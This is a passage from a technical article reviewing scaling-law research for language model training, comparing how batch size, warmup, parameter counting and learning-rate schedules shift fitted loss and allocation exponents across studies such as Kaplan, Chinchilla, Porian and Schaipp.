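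If the three-term law holds, the fixed-batch claim is true or false depending on whether the fit gives each batch size its own free floor. With free floors, all fixed-batch series share the exponent κ and differ only in floor and coefficient, but without them the exponents differ.

The losses vary much less than the exponents. After a hundredfold increase in data, the three growing-batch rules in the table give losses within 0.008 nats of each other, which is less than the three-term law's average error of 0.016 nats. Schaipp warns that the law isn't accurate enough to infer the loss at poorly chosen batch sizes, so the table illustrates the mechanism but shouldn't be used to forecast loss.

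### An earlier law with a hidden path

Before Schaipp, Shuai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size*, had tried to bring batch size into the scaling law. They trained models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted

L = 1.48 + 314.35/N^0.331 + 460.51/D^0.286

Batch size doesn't appear in this formula. Separate power laws describe the best batch size, so the results can be used to choose a batch size but not to predict the loss at a different one.

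The runs behind the formula used batch sizes from GPT-3, about half a million tokens for the three smaller models and a million for the two larger ones. For any one model, extra data therefore meant more steps at the same batch size. By the three-term law, 0.286 should be closer to a fixed-batch exponent than to a tuned one. In a second set of runs, with batches of 1 to 32 million tokens, Shuai and colleagues found that the best batch size grows as D^0.264. The tuned exponent would then be 0.286 × (1 − 0.264) = 0.21. This conversion is rough because Shuai and colleagues didn't fit α and β independently, but fixed their ratio in advance from an estimate of how the best model size grows with compute.

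Shuai and colleagues also report that the best batch size grows with compute as C^0.102. They found the number of steps at which each model was most efficient for its compute, then divided tokens by steps to get the batch size. But those runs used only two batch sizes, so the exponent mostly reflects the switch from half a million tokens to a million. They argue that the rule still holds because the runs with larger batches didn't improve the best loss at any compute budget, but they concede that batches below half a million tokens might have.

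Their measurements also suggest that the best path isn't a single power law. Below about 10 billion tokens, the best batch size grew in proportion to D, which keeps the number of steps constant at between 2,500 and 6,000. Above that, the best batch size grew more slowly, as D^0.264.

### Two data exponents from the same runs

Schaipp's own paper contains the most serious objection to the tuned exponent of 0.079. He also fitted the ordinary Chinchilla law to Li and colleagues' runs, using only the best batch size for each model and token budget. Both fits should describe the tuned envelope, but they disagree. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the fitted exponents.

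| | Direct Chinchilla fit | Three-term law on the tuned path |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.26 | 0 |
| Model-size exponent α | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Data exponent | 0.336 | 0.079 |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Compute exponent | 0.111 | 0.049 |

When compute increases a hundredfold, the model should be 22 times as large according to the direct fit, but 5.6 times as large according to the three-term law. Schaipp concludes that the three-term law isn't the most reliable tool for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data.

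Much of the gap comes from the floor, E, since a higher floor makes the fitted exponent steeper. When Schaipp added a penalty that pushed E away from zero, E rose to 0.73 and the other constants changed, but the rule for the optimal batch size hardly did. This makes sense because p* depends only on the ratio of μ to κ, so doubling both exponents doubles τ but leaves p* the same. A tuned exponent of 0.336 would fit the same batch-size rule if μ were 0.59 and κ were 0.78.

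The value of 0.079 is probably too low. A floor of zero would mean that a large enough model could predict every next token with certainty. The shape of the curve is also evidence against it. Between 2 and 100 billion tokens, a curve with a data exponent of 0.336 and a suitable floor can match the three-term envelope at both ends, but it is 0.054 nats lower in the middle. That gap is more than three times the three-term law's average error, so the runs should be enough to distinguish the two curves. Schaipp reports that the three-term law misses the measured losses at the smallest and largest token budgets, as expected if it is too straight. For a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the law predicts 2.06 nats, below the dataset's lowest loss of 2.12.

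Schaipp had to change a setting that limits the influence of outliers before the direct fit became stable, and he suspects that the range of model sizes is too narrow. The printed constants also don't reproduce the data. With B = 4,885.3 and the values in the table, the formula gives 3.0 nats for the same billion-parameter model, close to the highest loss in the dataset. This is possibly because he averages each constant over five fits. B and β compensate for each other within a fit, so their separate averages may not fit the data.

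The data determine the individual constants poorly, as separate fits to each model size show. Across Li and colleagues' seven model sizes, μ ranges from 0.075 to 0.151 and κ from 0.108 to 0.278. The floor in these fits includes the model-size term, so it should fall steadily as models grow. Instead it drops from 0.71 nats for the smallest model to 0.04, rises to 0.96, and falls to zero for the largest. The ratio of the fixed-batch exponent to the tuned one varies from 1.8 to 4.6.

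A second dataset, from the European project OpenEuroLLM, gives steadier results for single model sizes, but the three-term law fitted to all five sizes together disagrees with them. The single-size fits imply that the optimal batch size grows as D^0.43 to D^0.55 and that the tuned exponent is between 0.062 and 0.089. The joint fit gives a batch-size exponent of 0.69 and a tuned exponent of 0.049, both outside those ranges. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) located the optimum for each model and token budget directly and found M* ∝ N^0.145 × D^0.46, where the exponent on D agrees with the single-size fits.

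Their result also contradicts the three-term law's assumption that model size has no effect on the optimal batch size. In their fit, a model ten times as large needs a batch 1.4 times as large. The joint fit is distorted, possibly because it forces all model sizes to share one batch term and one step term.

So neither 0.336 nor 0.079 is a reliable measurement of the tuned data exponent. The ratio of the fixed-batch exponent to the tuned one is better supported, because calculating it requires only p*, which experimenters can measure without knowing the floor. The ratio is 1.9 with p* = 0.46 and 2.3 with Step Law's value of 0.571. This still assumes that the batch term and the step term are additive.

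### Momentum may remove the fixed-batch floor

The optimization theory behind the additive form also gives a reason to doubt that the fixed-batch floor is unavoidable. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proven upper bound on the size of the gradient that training reaches with Muon or a sign-based approximation of Adam. With the best learning rate and fixed momentum, the bound is a weighted sum of K^(−1/2) and M^(−1/2), which is the data part of the three-term law with μ = κ = 1/2. The optimal batch size then grows as D^(1/2), and the bound falls as D^(−1/4). If hardware caps the batch size, the bound stops falling at a level set by that cap.

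With momentum, each update follows a running average of recent gradients. Averaging over more steps reduces noise, as a larger batch does. Shulgin and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the weight of the newest gradient in this average shrinks in proportion to M/D^(1/2), with the learning rate adjusted to match. The bound then falls as D^(−1/4) on every path with p up to 1/2, including a fixed batch size (p = 0). On steeper paths it falls only as D^(−(1−p)/2), because the run has too few steps and more averaging can't make up for that.

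A different bound, from Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, also has momentum that changes with the target. It concerns the loss itself, and it is proportional to the largest of three terms:

M/D, D^(−1/3) and D^(−1/3) × M^(−1/6)

The first term dominates when the batch is too large for the budget, the second over a middle range, and the third when the batch is small. At any fixed batch size, the error eventually falls as D^(−1/3). A small batch raises the coefficient but does not change the exponent. The exponent also stays at 1/3 on every path with p up to 2/3. The proof assumes that the gradient is at least proportional to the remaining loss. Islamov and colleagues checked this assumption on a 124-million-parameter model, where it held well once the loss was below 5 nats.

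If these bounds describe real training, much of the path dependence in the three-term law comes from the usual practice of leaving momentum at a standard value. Retuning momentum at each budget would then give nearly the same exponent at any fixed batch size. But upper bounds needn't match actual losses, and both analyses leave out features of ordinary runs. Shulgin and colleagues assume a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Their training experiment, on a 160-million-parameter transformer, doesn't test the prediction because they kept Adam's averaging settings fixed. Von Rütte and colleagues did vary the setting for squared gradients, and found little benefit from changing it with batch size.

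### The best learning rate depends on the path too

A tuned series needs a rule for the learning rate, and the exponent in that rule changes with the path as well. Shulgin and colleagues suppose that the best learning rate varies as M^u/K^v. Along a path with M ∝ D^p, it then varies as

D^(up − v(1−p))

The best learning rate falls with more steps and rises with larger batches, so its exponent in D can have either sign. In their theory with tuned momentum, u is 1/4 and v is 3/4, so the exponent is p − 3/4. The best learning rate therefore falls with D at a fixed batch size but can rise if the batch grows faster than D^0.75.

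In the OpenEuroLLM runs, Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose as D^0.086 when they tuned it together with batch size, but fell as D grew when batch size was fixed. In their model for arbitrary batch sizes, the best learning rate varies roughly as M^0.80 × D^(−0.24) around the middle of their range. Substituting M ∝ D^0.46 gives D^0.13, a positive exponent close to the directly measured 0.086.

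The theory doesn't predict the measured values. In Li and colleagues' runs, the best learning rate rose as D^0.307, but with their batch-size rule the theory's exponent, p − 3/4, is −0.18. Shulgin and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and leave open whether it comes from the tuning procedure, the assumptions or a loose bound.

Applying a learning-rate rule fitted under a different batch-size rule can bend a scaling curve. Suppose an experimenter tunes the learning rate at 10 billion tokens, then trains on 1 trillion with a batch size that grows as D^0.46. The exponent of −0.24 from fixed-batch runs would cut the learning rate to a third, while the jointly tuned exponent of 0.086 would raise it by half, so the two resulting rates would differ by a factor of 4.5. With the fixed-batch exponent, only the smallest runs would be well tuned, and the measured slope would be too shallow.

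## How much of the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement came from batch size and warmup?

The two best-known scaling studies disagree about how to divide a compute budget C between model size and data. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, nearly all of which used the same batch size, the best model size grew as C^a with a = 0.88. After they corrected for batch size, a fell to 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla study, estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as many tokens if a is 0.73, but both would grow 3.2 times if a is 0.50.

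The difference becomes large over a long extrapolation. For Chinchilla's training budget of about 5.88 × 10^23 floating-point operations, Kaplan and colleagues' corrected law gives a model of 816 billion parameters trained on about 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules at 10^21 operations, where Kaplan's gives 4.68 billion parameters and their own gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

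### The schedule hypothesis

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same cosine schedule for all their models, with the learning rate reaching zero after about 130 billion tokens, and had taken losses from partway through the runs. A model that has seen 5 billion tokens on this schedule still has almost its full learning rate. Its loss is higher than it would be if the learning rate had fallen by then, so short runs look worse than they should. If this affects the shortest runs most, small compute budgets will seem to favor small models trained for a long time. The estimated best model size then starts too low and grows too fast as compute increases.

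To support their claim that learning-rate schedules contributed to the disagreement, Hoffmann et al. tested schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the training run. Schedules more than 25 percent too long clearly raised the final loss, but the test didn't show that a mismatched schedule changes the allocation exponent. They also mentioned that most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan et al.'s had fewer than 100 million. This difference could affect the fitted exponent because the best model size doesn't follow a perfectly straight line on log-log axes.

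### Removing the differences one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the steep exponent and then removed its suspected causes one by one. They analyzed over 900 training runs of 16 transformers, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. The compute budgets ranged from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 operations, each double the previous one. For each budget, they interpolated between model sizes to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to these sizes as a function of compute.

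Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the cosine decay with a constant learning rate after warmup. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Setup | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) | 8 to 1,536 |
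| Output layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | 14 to 16 |

On RefinedWeb, the exponent falls by 0.338 in total. Counting the output layer accounts for 0.129 of this, the shorter warmup for 0.104, and tuning for 0.105. The tuning figure is measured from the third row because neither that setup nor the tuned one has any real decay.

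These shares could depend on the order of the changes, but Porian and colleagues checked the share for tuning in another experiment. They kept the long warmup and left the output layer out of the count, but used the tuned settings. The exponent was 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated by correcting for batch size. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 if it is the first change and by 0.105 if it is the last.

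Batch size and the settings that go with it explain about a third of the gap between the uncorrected exponent and 0.50. They explain little of the remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.50, because the 2020 correction had already accounted for batch size. That remaining gap comes from warmup and from how parameters were counted.

### Why warmup and batch size distort small runs

The smallest budget shows both problems. At 15 tokens per parameter, about the best ratio in the tuned runs, 1.25 × 10^16 operations will train a 12-million-parameter model on 177 million tokens. That is only about 340 steps in batches of 2^19 (524,288) tokens. The 2020 warmup lasted 3,000 steps, so this run would end with the learning rate at 11 percent of its peak. At the largest budget and the same ratio, a 530-million-parameter model trains for about 15,000 steps, and warmup takes up only a fifth of them.

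With a small compute budget, the best choice was therefore a much smaller model trained for longer, so that training could get through the warmup. Once the budget was large enough for that, the best number of tokens grew slowly and nearly all the extra compute went into model size, which raised the model-size exponent.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with a warmup that lasts one token per parameter. The exact length mattered little within a wide range. In a test with a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, warmups from a quarter of a token to 8 tokens per parameter all gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546. A warmup of 16 tokens per parameter, about four fifths of the run, raised the loss to 3.586.

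Kaplan and colleagues tested many learning-rate schedules and concluded that the choice mostly didn't matter, as long as the learning rates summed over the run were large enough. But they ran those tests on a 3-million-parameter model for 250,000 steps, so a 3,000-step warmup took up only about 1 percent of training. In a run of a few hundred steps, the summed learning rate is too small to meet their condition. They also acknowledged that short runs might tolerate higher learning rates, which they hadn't tried.

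The fixed batch size distorts the exponent in a similar way. A model that gets only 340 updates is poorly trained even with a short warmup, so small budgets favor smaller models and more tokens. The tuned batch size ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and matched the 2020 batch size only at about 220 million parameters. With the tuned batch size, the 12-million-parameter model in the example trained for between 2,000 and 2,700 steps.

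Porian and colleagues chose these values from a sweep of 642 runs, each with 20 tokens per parameter. From the smallest model to the largest, the batch size grows 32-fold and the number of tokens, D, grows 174-fold, which corresponds to batch size scaling as D^0.67. This is close to the D^0.69 that Schaipp derived from DeepSeek's rule.

Poor tuning explained part of the small-batch disadvantage in the sweep. AdamW's β2 setting (unrelated to the data exponent β) sets how many steps its average of squared gradients covers, about 20 at the usual value of 0.95 and about 100 at 0.99. When Porian and colleagues used only 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for small models. Adding 0.99 and 0.999 improved the small-batch runs and restored a clear trend. Even then, each model's loss rose again when the batch size fell below its best value, though they suspect that further tuning might help.

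The fall of 0.105 in the last row of the table is the combined effect of changing batch size, learning rate and β2, so it doesn't show how much came from batch size alone. The sweep also used the ratio of tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which could have favored their result. Porian and colleagues estimated that tuning each ratio separately would move the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from the 2020 value. At a larger scale, with 901 million parameters and 14 billion training tokens, the tuned settings gave a loss of 2.943, lower than any of the 12 alternatives.

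### Why matching the decay changed so little

At these budgets, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens. By that point, a cosine curve designed for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. All the runs therefore had practically no decay, whereas the schedule hypothesis requires the missing decay to affect the short runs in particular. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.031, and the tuned runs reached an exponent of 0.497 without any decay.

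Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got a similar result with five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 with no decay, 0.46 with one cosine schedule per model (the 2020 type), and 0.49 with a separate cosine schedule for each of six token budgets (the 2022 type). Moving from the 2020 type to the 2022 type raised the exponent slightly, whereas the hypothesis predicts a fall. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model had a larger effect, lowering the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49.

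The hypothesis is still partly right if "schedule" includes warmup. Porian and colleagues concede that the original wording allows this reading, but Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their supporting test.

### Parameter counting as a rival explanation

Pearce and Song argue that most of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute, not from training. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, along with the arithmetic for the output layer. This omission hardly matters in a large model, but it does in a small one. Excluding input embeddings, the output layer holds 94 percent of the parameters in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8 percent in their largest.

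If a transformer keeps its proportions as it grows, the parameters inside its layers increase as the cube of its width, while the vocabulary matrices increase only in proportion to the width. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models:

N_total = N_inner + 47,491 × N_inner^(1/3)

N_inner, the number of parameters excluding embeddings, equals the number of embedding parameters at about 10 million. In models so small that the vocabulary matrices dominate, total parameters grow in proportion to the width w. If the number of tokens D should grow equally with total parameters, it also grows in proportion to w. N_inner grows as w³, so compute without embeddings, 6 × N_inner × D, grows as w⁴. The best N_inner therefore grows as that compute to the power 3/4, although the exponent for total parameters and total compute is 1/2.

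To estimate the effect over a realistic range, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. They fitted an exponent of 0.78 using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 0.74 using the original constants. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. In these runs, counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and excluding embeddings gave 0.74.

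This account gives an exponent of 0.73 without relying on batch size or warmup, but it has weaknesses. The simulation applies the Chinchilla law to models tens of thousands of times smaller than those used in the original fit. The models actually trained were also tiny, with a context length of only 16 tokens. The account also doesn't explain the uncorrected exponent of 0.88, because the simulated runs waste no tokens on oversized batches.

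Later experiments confirm that the choice of which parameters to count can alone move the exponent this far. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied models whose units pass on binary signals, with 16,384 tokens in every batch. In one set of runs, the exponent was 0.748 when they left the vocabulary matrices out of the count, 0.624 when they included the output matrix and 0.556 when they included both. The last figure is uncertain, since fits to two, three and four compute budgets gave 0.454, 0.537 and 0.556. For two-layer transformers at a fixed batch size, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports an exponent of 0.742 without embeddings and nearly equal growth of model and data with them.

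The effects of omitting the output layer from the count and of the long warmup probably overlap. If the true exponent is one half, Pearce and Song's formula predicts that the omission alone would raise it to about 0.75 for Porian and colleagues' models. The measured exponent was 0.717 with both the omission and the long warmup. The omission may therefore explain more of the gap than the 0.129 in the table, and warmup less. Neither paper reports an experiment at this scale with tuned settings, a short warmup and the output layer left out of the count, which would separate the two effects. The original runs can't be reanalyzed because the raw data from 2020 are not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes this and uses Porian and colleagues' long-warmup runs as a substitute.

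The Chinchilla result is less sensitive to the counting method than Kaplan's because its models were larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those given by a standard formula, but that fitting with either set gave about the same constants. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes only the coefficient A, while adding the same number to every count changes the exponent α, because the addition is proportionally larger for small models. Changing the added number from about −40 million to +40 million raised α from 0.199 to 0.481 and left β almost unchanged. With β at 0.366, the allocation exponent would fall from 0.65 to 0.43.

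Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found that the way of counting parameters made little difference and that tuning mattered most. But they judged each scaling law mainly by how well it predicted the loss of larger models, and a law can predict loss well under several definitions of N while still giving a different allocation exponent for each.

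### Allocation and loss give different answers

In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the allocation exponent was a poor guide to the loss. Their reproduction of the 2020 setup and their tuned runs reached nearly the same lowest loss at each compute budget, although the allocation exponents were 0.835 and 0.497, respectively. In the reproduction, the long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small models, but leaving the output layer out of the compute count understated how much compute those models used. The effects of these two errors on the lowest loss cancelled, perhaps by coincidence.

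For the tuned runs, Porian and colleagues fitted a compute exponent of about 0.1, twice the 0.050 from 2020. The new fit includes a loss floor and the old one didn't, which probably explains more of the difference than better training does, because the two loss curves overlap closely. Pearce and Song's simulation shows how large this effect can be. They started from a law in which reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178), excluded embeddings, fitted no floor and got an exponent of 0.069, not far from the 0.057 of the uncorrected 2020 runs.

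The shorter warmup and the tuned settings each lowered the loss by up to half a nat at the smallest budgets, but made no significant difference at the largest. Like the 2020 correction for batch size, both corrections therefore make the loss curve shallower, and they support the fixed-batch claim only over a limited range.

Lourie and colleagues found the same decline in sensitivity. As models grew from 4 million to 134 million parameters, the share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 to 28.1 percent.

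These errors affect size predictions for large models mainly through extrapolation. At 8 × 10^19 operations, the corrected 2020 law gives an optimal size of 1.2 billion parameters, and Porian and colleagues' tuned law gives about 0.9 billion. At Chinchilla's budget, the 2020 law gives the 816 billion mentioned above, while the tuned law comes within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size. The largest budget used to fit the tuned law was about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

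Learning-rate decay, by contrast, barely changed the best model size, but its benefit to the loss grew with compute, and the loss seemed to fall faster with decay. That makes decay a better candidate than warmup or batch size for changing the slope of the tuned envelope. The evidence is only suggestive, because the runs with decay didn't use the tuned settings, and a curve with a loss floor, fitted to those runs, extrapolated poorly.

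## Do the learning-rate schedule and the length of training change the slope?

Most schedules depend on the planned length of the run, which makes it hard to test whether decay steepens the loss curve. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from partway through a cosine schedule can't be used in place of the end of a shorter run, because the learning rate is still too high. The mid-run losses that Kaplan and colleagues used have the same problem.

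While the learning rate is high, noisy updates keep pushing the parameters away from the best values nearby, which raises the loss. When the learning rate falls, the parameters settle closer to those values and the loss drops. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* by training at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cutting it to 0.00009. They compared the loss with that of a run that stayed at the higher rate, at points where the learning rates summed over all steps so far were equal. The gap grew gradually to about 0.09 nats and then levelled off.

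### One long run instead of many

Hägele and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that the best loss at a given step count comes from a cosine schedule of that length. A scaling study with cosine schedules therefore needs a separate run from scratch for every combination of model size and token budget.

A constant-then-decay schedule avoids this. After warmup, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero in a short final phase, the cooldown. The experimenter trains each model once at the constant rate, saves checkpoints, and starts a separate cooldown from each. Every cooldown produces a model equivalent to one from a complete shorter run.

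Training one model to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter with cosine schedules takes four separate runs, which total 70 tokens per parameter. If the last 10 percent of each run is a cooldown instead, the runs can share a constant phase of 22.5 tokens per parameter, and the four cooldowns add 7, for a total of 29.5. On these assumptions, Hägele and colleagues estimate that the whole set of Chinchilla models would have needed 2.36 × 10^23 operations instead of 5.59 × 10^23.

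They also tested whether 20 percent cooldowns from a single run, which take less compute than separate cosine runs, give the same scaling curve. They trained models of 33 million to 360 million parameters to 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter with both methods, which reached almost the same loss for every combination of model size and training length. Over this fairly narrow range, the choice between these schedules changed neither the level nor the slope of the curve.

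### Loss laws that include the schedule

A run that never lowers its learning rate behaves differently. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted the loss of a 594-million-parameter model at every step of two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule:

L = 2.628 + 0.429/S^0.550 − 0.411 × Z

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Z measures how far the learning rate has fallen, with a delay because the loss takes roughly a thousand steps to respond to a cut. The formula predicted the losses of 60,000-step runs with other schedules to within about 0.2 percent on average.

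Under this formula, the benefit of decay is limited. In a long training run, a full decay from the peak of 0.0002 to zero brings Z to 0.2, which lowers the loss by 0.082 nats. But a cosine schedule also halves S, which slows progress. The table applies the formula to two run lengths.

| Steps | Constant learning rate | Cosine to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.921 | 2.979 |
| 100,000 | 2.711 | 2.667 |

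Runs shorter than about 25,000 steps reach a lower loss with a constant learning rate, and longer runs reach a lower loss with a cosine schedule. Tissue and colleagues conclude that the loss has a shallower slope with a constant learning rate. Whether the exponent also differs depends on the loss floor used for each schedule. If each schedule has its own floor, both have an exponent of 0.550 for long runs, but the cosine schedule has a larger coefficient and a lower floor (2.546, compared with 2.628 for the constant learning rate). If both schedules use the lower floor, the slope between 10,000 and 100,000 steps is 0.55 for the cosine schedule and 0.36 for the constant learning rate.

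The lower floor is the better choice for both, since the unpredictability of the text can't depend on the schedule. The extra 0.082 nats in the constant runs is noise that decay would have removed. This noise flattens the curve as the budget grows, as the batch term does in a fixed-batch series under the three-term law. However, Tissue and colleagues' comparison uses the same peak learning rate for every run length. A short cosine run might do better with a higher peak, so the crossing at 25,000 steps doesn't describe the tuned envelope.

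Luo and colleagues replaced the delayed response in this formula, which levels off exponentially, with one that follows a power law. For each of three models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, they fitted the new formula to three runs of at most 24,000 steps. Its average error on unseen schedules, including runs of 72,000 steps, was 0.004 to 0.005 nats, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for Tissue and colleagues' formula. For the smallest model, the new formula stayed accurate when they halved or doubled the batch size, but its fitted constants changed. This result doesn't settle the fixed-batch claim, because a law's exponent may change even when its form doesn't.

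Both laws limit the benefit of decay for a given model, but the limit may grow with model size. Tissue and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss more in larger models, so they multiplied the decay term in their law by a positive power of N. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds the same kind of term to a law for models trained on text and images. There, the benefit grew with model size for text but hardly changed for image captions. If the benefit grows while the reducible loss shrinks, the curve would be steeper with decay than without it, as Porian and colleagues' runs suggested. The benefit can't keep growing indefinitely, because the formula would eventually predict a loss below the floor.

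Optimization theory suggests a smaller effect on the slope. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) find that for convex losses, a cooldown removes only logarithmic factors from the error bound.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes of whole loss curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on small images and records of chess games, each for its compute-optimal number of tokens. They then rescaled each loss curve by plotting the reducible loss, divided by its final value, against the fraction of training completed, x. The curves for all model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, which they call collapse.

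With a constant learning rate, collapse follows from the Chinchilla law. The best allocation of compute keeps the data term at α/β times the model-size term. At fraction x of the run, the data term is x^(−β) times its final value, while the model-size term is unchanged. The rescaled curve is therefore

Φ(x) = (r/x^β + 1)/(r + 1), where r = α/β

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the reducible loss halfway through the run is 14 percent above its final value, regardless of model size.

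Because the loss curves collapse, the reducible loss halfway through training is 1.14 times the final reducible loss at every compute budget. If the final reducible loss falls as a power of compute, the halfway loss therefore falls with the same exponent. Stopping every run at the same fraction of its planned length changes the power law's coefficient but not its exponent.

The curves also collapsed with decaying schedules, although each schedule produced a different shared shape. During decay, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the random variation between repeated runs of one model. Qiu and colleagues explained this by modelling the extra loss from noise as the learning rate multiplied by the variance of the gradient. At any given fraction of training, the variance was roughly proportional to the reducible loss, by a factor that didn't depend on model size. Under this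 explanation, changing the schedule multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor in every model, which changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its slope.

This result conflicts with the schedule-aware laws, in which learning-rate decay subtracts an amount that doesn't shrink as the loss falls. Qiu and colleagues find it puzzling, because randomness in the data should add gradient noise even in a perfect model, so the variance should follow the total loss, not just the reducible part. If the variance does follow the total loss for ordinary text, where the irreducible loss is high, a constant learning rate would leave a fixed amount of excess loss, as in Tissue and colleagues' formula. The experiments on images and chess games don't settle whether this happens for text.

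Differences in the learning rate could also explain part of the conflict. If the peak learning rate is too high for the larger models in a series, those models have more noise for decay to remove, so the benefit of decay appears to grow with model size. Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with model width by an established rule.

Collapse is very sensitive to how settings change with scale. In the chess experiment, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as N^1.02. When Qiu and colleagues used N^1.2 instead, the curves separated, although the final losses were only slightly worse. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the same change would alter the compute slope by less than 0.001 for a billion-parameter model that starts at 20 tokens per parameter and grows tenfold. So curves that fail to collapse indicate a badly chosen growth rule, but the exponent may have hardly changed.

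### The same exponent at every fraction of training

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extended collapse to much larger language models. Most of their text models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. They trained these models with a variant of Muon on 20 tokens per parameter, and combined the shared curve Φ(x) with a power law for the final loss:

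L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L_off + Φ(x) × (E + 116.5/C^0.091)

L_off is a fitted offset. At any fixed x, Φ(x) is a constant, so the loss falls with compute as C^(−0.091) whether it is measured at 30 percent of training, at 60 percent or at the end. The coefficient and the floor change with x. The shared exponent therefore follows from the formula, and Bu and colleagues don't report separate measurements of it at each fraction. The evidence for it is the formula's fit, which accounts for more than 99.7 percent of the variation in loss at each fraction plotted.

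They then fitted the formula to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent throughout the run. This is a weak test of the exponent because the 7-billion-parameter model used only 2.8 times as much compute as the largest fitted model. Raising the exponent from 0.091 to 0.10 would change the predicted reducible loss by less than 1 percent.

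A second forecast, by Bu and colleagues, covers a wider range. It predicts the loss of Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (80 billion active per token) and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. They combined Microsoft's published law for the final loss, which has an exponent of 0.177, with a shared curve fitted to smaller models and to the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints. The forecast extrapolates about 130-fold in compute. The final loss was within 0.3 percent of the prediction, and the largest error at any later checkpoint was 0.68 percent. Over that range of compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent would shift the final loss by about 0.7 percent, so this result constrains the slope much more tightly than the first forecast does. It applies to only one training recipe, with 625 tokens per active parameter at every model size.

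Bu and colleagues' method has several conditions:

- The number of tokens per parameter is the same for every model.
- The schedule has the same shape in every run and decays to a fixed fraction of its peak. A constant learning rate doesn't qualify.
- The optimizer is the same, and the peak learning rate and the weight decay both shrink as 1/√K. Keeping the product of learning rate, weight decay and K constant is enough for the curves to collapse.
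- The fit leaves out a burn-in period at the start, which was 372 steps in the 7-billion-parameter forecast. Without this offset, the average error rose from 0.16 percent to 0.71 percent.
- The models are large enough, with at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter or 1 billion at 100.

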